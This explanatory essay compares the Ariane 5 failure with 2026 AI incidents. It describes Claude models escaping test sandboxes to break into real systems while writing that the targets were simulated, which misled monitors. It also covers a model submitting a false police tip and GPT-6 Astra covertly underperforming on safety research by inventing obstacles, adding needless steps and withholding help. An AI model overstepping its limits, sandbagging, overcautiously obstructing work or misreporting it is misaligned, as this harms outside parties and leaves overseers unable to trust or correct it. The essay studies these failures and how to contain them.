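According to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996), the European and French space agencies strengthened the rocket's qualification review within a week. The board then recommended 14 changes, such as adding the trajectory to the specifications and testing with as much real equipment as possible. Two of them would have helped even if nobody had suspected the velocity variable. One was to run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it, and the other was to never let a sensor stop sending its best estimate.

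The second of these is risky when a unit's hardware is broken, because the unit may send plausible but wrong data, and it is then better to switch to the healthy one. A unit could instead keep transmitting but mark its data as doubtful, so that the main computer would use them only if it had nothing better. A separately written backup program might also have saved the rocket, but two teams working from a specification that omitted the trajectory could both have chosen too small a number format.

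### Cybersecurity tests with an open connection

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. It soon found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, and found a fourth in August.

All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. An outside partner had built the test environments, which should have had no internet connection. The models' prompts stated that there was none, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards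 of released versions because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

The consequences varied, as Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September.

| Model | Consequence | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside system and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of tokens |
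| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

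The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic found it. The fourth dated from January, and Anthropic found it about seven months later. In July, Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The first search had covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in that group while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator.

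At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models kept writing that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, and that the model was reckless in pursuing the task.

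Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reviews records after the fact would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model wrote that everything was simulated and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true. It flagged about 1% of the actions with the written reasoning included and about 50% without it. In the internal research model's case, the monitor flagged nothing when given only the actions, and it caught the incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had done. A company would therefore do well to run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

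Anthropic paused the tests and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside partners must now verify that an environment is sealed before every test. They must also state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, and check that each task can be solved. The last check matters because in three of the four incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to others. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

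### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The model, which was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

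Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not known about it because it had gone to a spam folder. Anthropic said this and the other incidents in its October report had minimal real-world impact. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They also argued that although their own safeguards had limited the damage, the incident was no less serious, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*.

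Anthropic was right about the outcome, but it depended on a spam filter outside Anthropic's control. One intercepted tip is very little evidence of how many similar tips the filter would catch. The police's complaint about the delay is also fair, though most of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip. If Anthropic had reported it that day, the police would have heard only nine days sooner.

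In most of the cases in the October report, Claude could not complete a task and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes another case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. The Philadelphia tip seems to be a different problem, because no instruction prohibited Claude from submitting the form.

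Anthropic ended the test process and added a validation step for future tests, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports. It also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Less work on safety research

On 20 August 2026, OpenAI first noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing strangely poor work on safety research. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of OpenAI's November account, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

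OpenAI had tested Astra before release and reported that it was significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. The tests covered harmful actions, but the harm here came from work the model left undone. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the problem too. In most of the sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

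Researchers found the problem when a project on sabotage by AI models was stuck for days with Astra, then moved quickly once the team switched to another model. OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol did essentially equally well on both.

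Nobody could notice such a gap from a single task, because the model failed on most items in both versions. A tester would need about 490 independent items in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 16% at the usual 5% significance level. A user who never sees a matched task has no reason to think the model could have done better.

Figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* show that the gap was associated with ethical doubts. It was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases in which the model wrote that it would secretly withhold help, and fell to 0.75 points only after OpenAI excluded every case with even a brief ethical doubt. The simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious about tasks such as training another model to evade monitors. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety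 research, but could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. One grader used in this stage scored secretly withholding help somewhat higher than refusing or finishing the work. A set of fine-tuning examples also made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions. When OpenAI subtracted that set's effect from the finished model, the gap disappeared, but other experiments did not show that the examples alone had caused it.

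OpenAI is developing new tests and monitors for this behaviour. The models that followed may have a related problem. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these models were more likely than Astra, in OpenAI's own evaluations, to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work.

### Safeguards that needed no prediction

People had foreseen more about these failures than the outcomes suggest. The Ariane engineers had examined the variable that failed and decided it was safe. Anthropic had reported milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models. Several research groups had looked for signs that AI might sabotage safety research. The false tip comes closest to a failure that nobody had listed, because it didn't fall under any of the five kinds of action that the instructions covered.

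| Case | What the builders did not know | Time until someone noticed | What could have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | That new flight conditions would trigger an old fault | None | Turning off functions that the flight did not need |
| Cybersecurity tests | That the tests were online, and how often models would attack real systems if they were | About three to seven months | A second barrier that ended any run with an outside connection |
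| False tip | That the model might submit false information through a form | 72 days | Copies of web pages, or access that allowed only reading |
| Astra | That the model might quietly do less, and how often | Unknown | Giving a sample of the work to a different model as well |

A second barrier would have had plenty of time to act in the Mythos 5 incident. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the malicious package at about its 1,400th. Ending the run between those two actions would have prevented the publication, and would not have required knowing what the model was planning.

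An alarm alone may not stop a failure quickly enough. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI model that should have been offline during training reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, far sooner than in the Anthropic cases, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours.

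For the web tests, a list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because any action that someone forgot to list would have been blocked rather than allowed. A copy of each web page would have let the model practise filling in forms without sending them to anyone, but copied pages do not respond like real ones, so the test would have been less realistic.

Limiting what Astra could do would not have helped, because it did harm by doing too little. Giving the same tasks to a different model could reveal the problem, as it did for the stalled project, provided the second model did not have the same tendency to do too little. Running tasks twice costs extra, so a company would probably repeat only some of them.

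Limited exposure can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a small number of employees access to a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, then added tests and monitoring before restoring limited use.

### Rates, near misses and hindsight

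An incident report that covers many runs may still not give a useful failure rate. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A later search covered about 481 million records and found seven, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because that search included so many records from activities unrelated to hacking. A company needs to know how often a model will attack real systems if a test leaves the connection open, and neither rate measures that.

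For a systematic failure, an explanation can be more informative than a count. One failure in one flight is compatible with almost any failure rate. But once the board understood the mechanism, it could tell that the fault would shut down both units on every flight with that trajectory and on none of the Ariane 4 flights. No comparable explanation exists for Astra, but OpenAI measured a frequency. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests from employees' everyday use, Astra wrote that it would withhold help without telling the user. Both figures exclude any cases in which it withheld help without writing that it would.

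Near misses are mostly absent from incident reports because they cause no harm that would prompt an investigation. Anthropic found some only because it was already looking. Its review turned up other misconfigured test environments that models had made use of without breaking into anything outside them. The police would probably never have learned of the false tip if Anthropic had not told them. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results can therefore look worse than one that does not search.

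Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Anthropic's search of 481 million records found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but a search that caught 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four. Claude did the final review, and the written reasoning that misled one of Anthropic's monitors might also mislead Claude.

People can also draw the wrong lessons from a single case. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents. When researchers later replayed the run from that point, the model backed away only 5% to 6% of the time.

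Remedies that look obvious after an incident need testing too. Anthropic suggested in July that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In later replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Limits stated at the start might work better, because the model would read them before it had begun an attack. Still, the result suggests that an instruction may not keep working through more than 1,000 actions. With Astra, an instruction to be careful widened the gap between safety and capabilities work by 50%.

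Hindsight can also make a past decision look easier than it was. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up on impossible tasks. It released the version without them. Employees found that version much more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. It has since found that a version trained on a wider set of such exercises showed less biased reasoning, but it did not have that evidence when it chose.

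One way to judge a remedy is to ask whether it would have worked in a case that did not inspire it. Checking that a test environment is sealed would not have helped with the false tip, or with an incident involving Mythos 5 that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, because testers had deliberately allowed internet access in both cases. A monitor that enforced the written limits would also have missed the false tip, because the limits allowed forms. Applied to AI agents, the Ariane board's rule against running unneeded functions would mean removing every power that a task does not require. That could have prevented both the false tip and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests.
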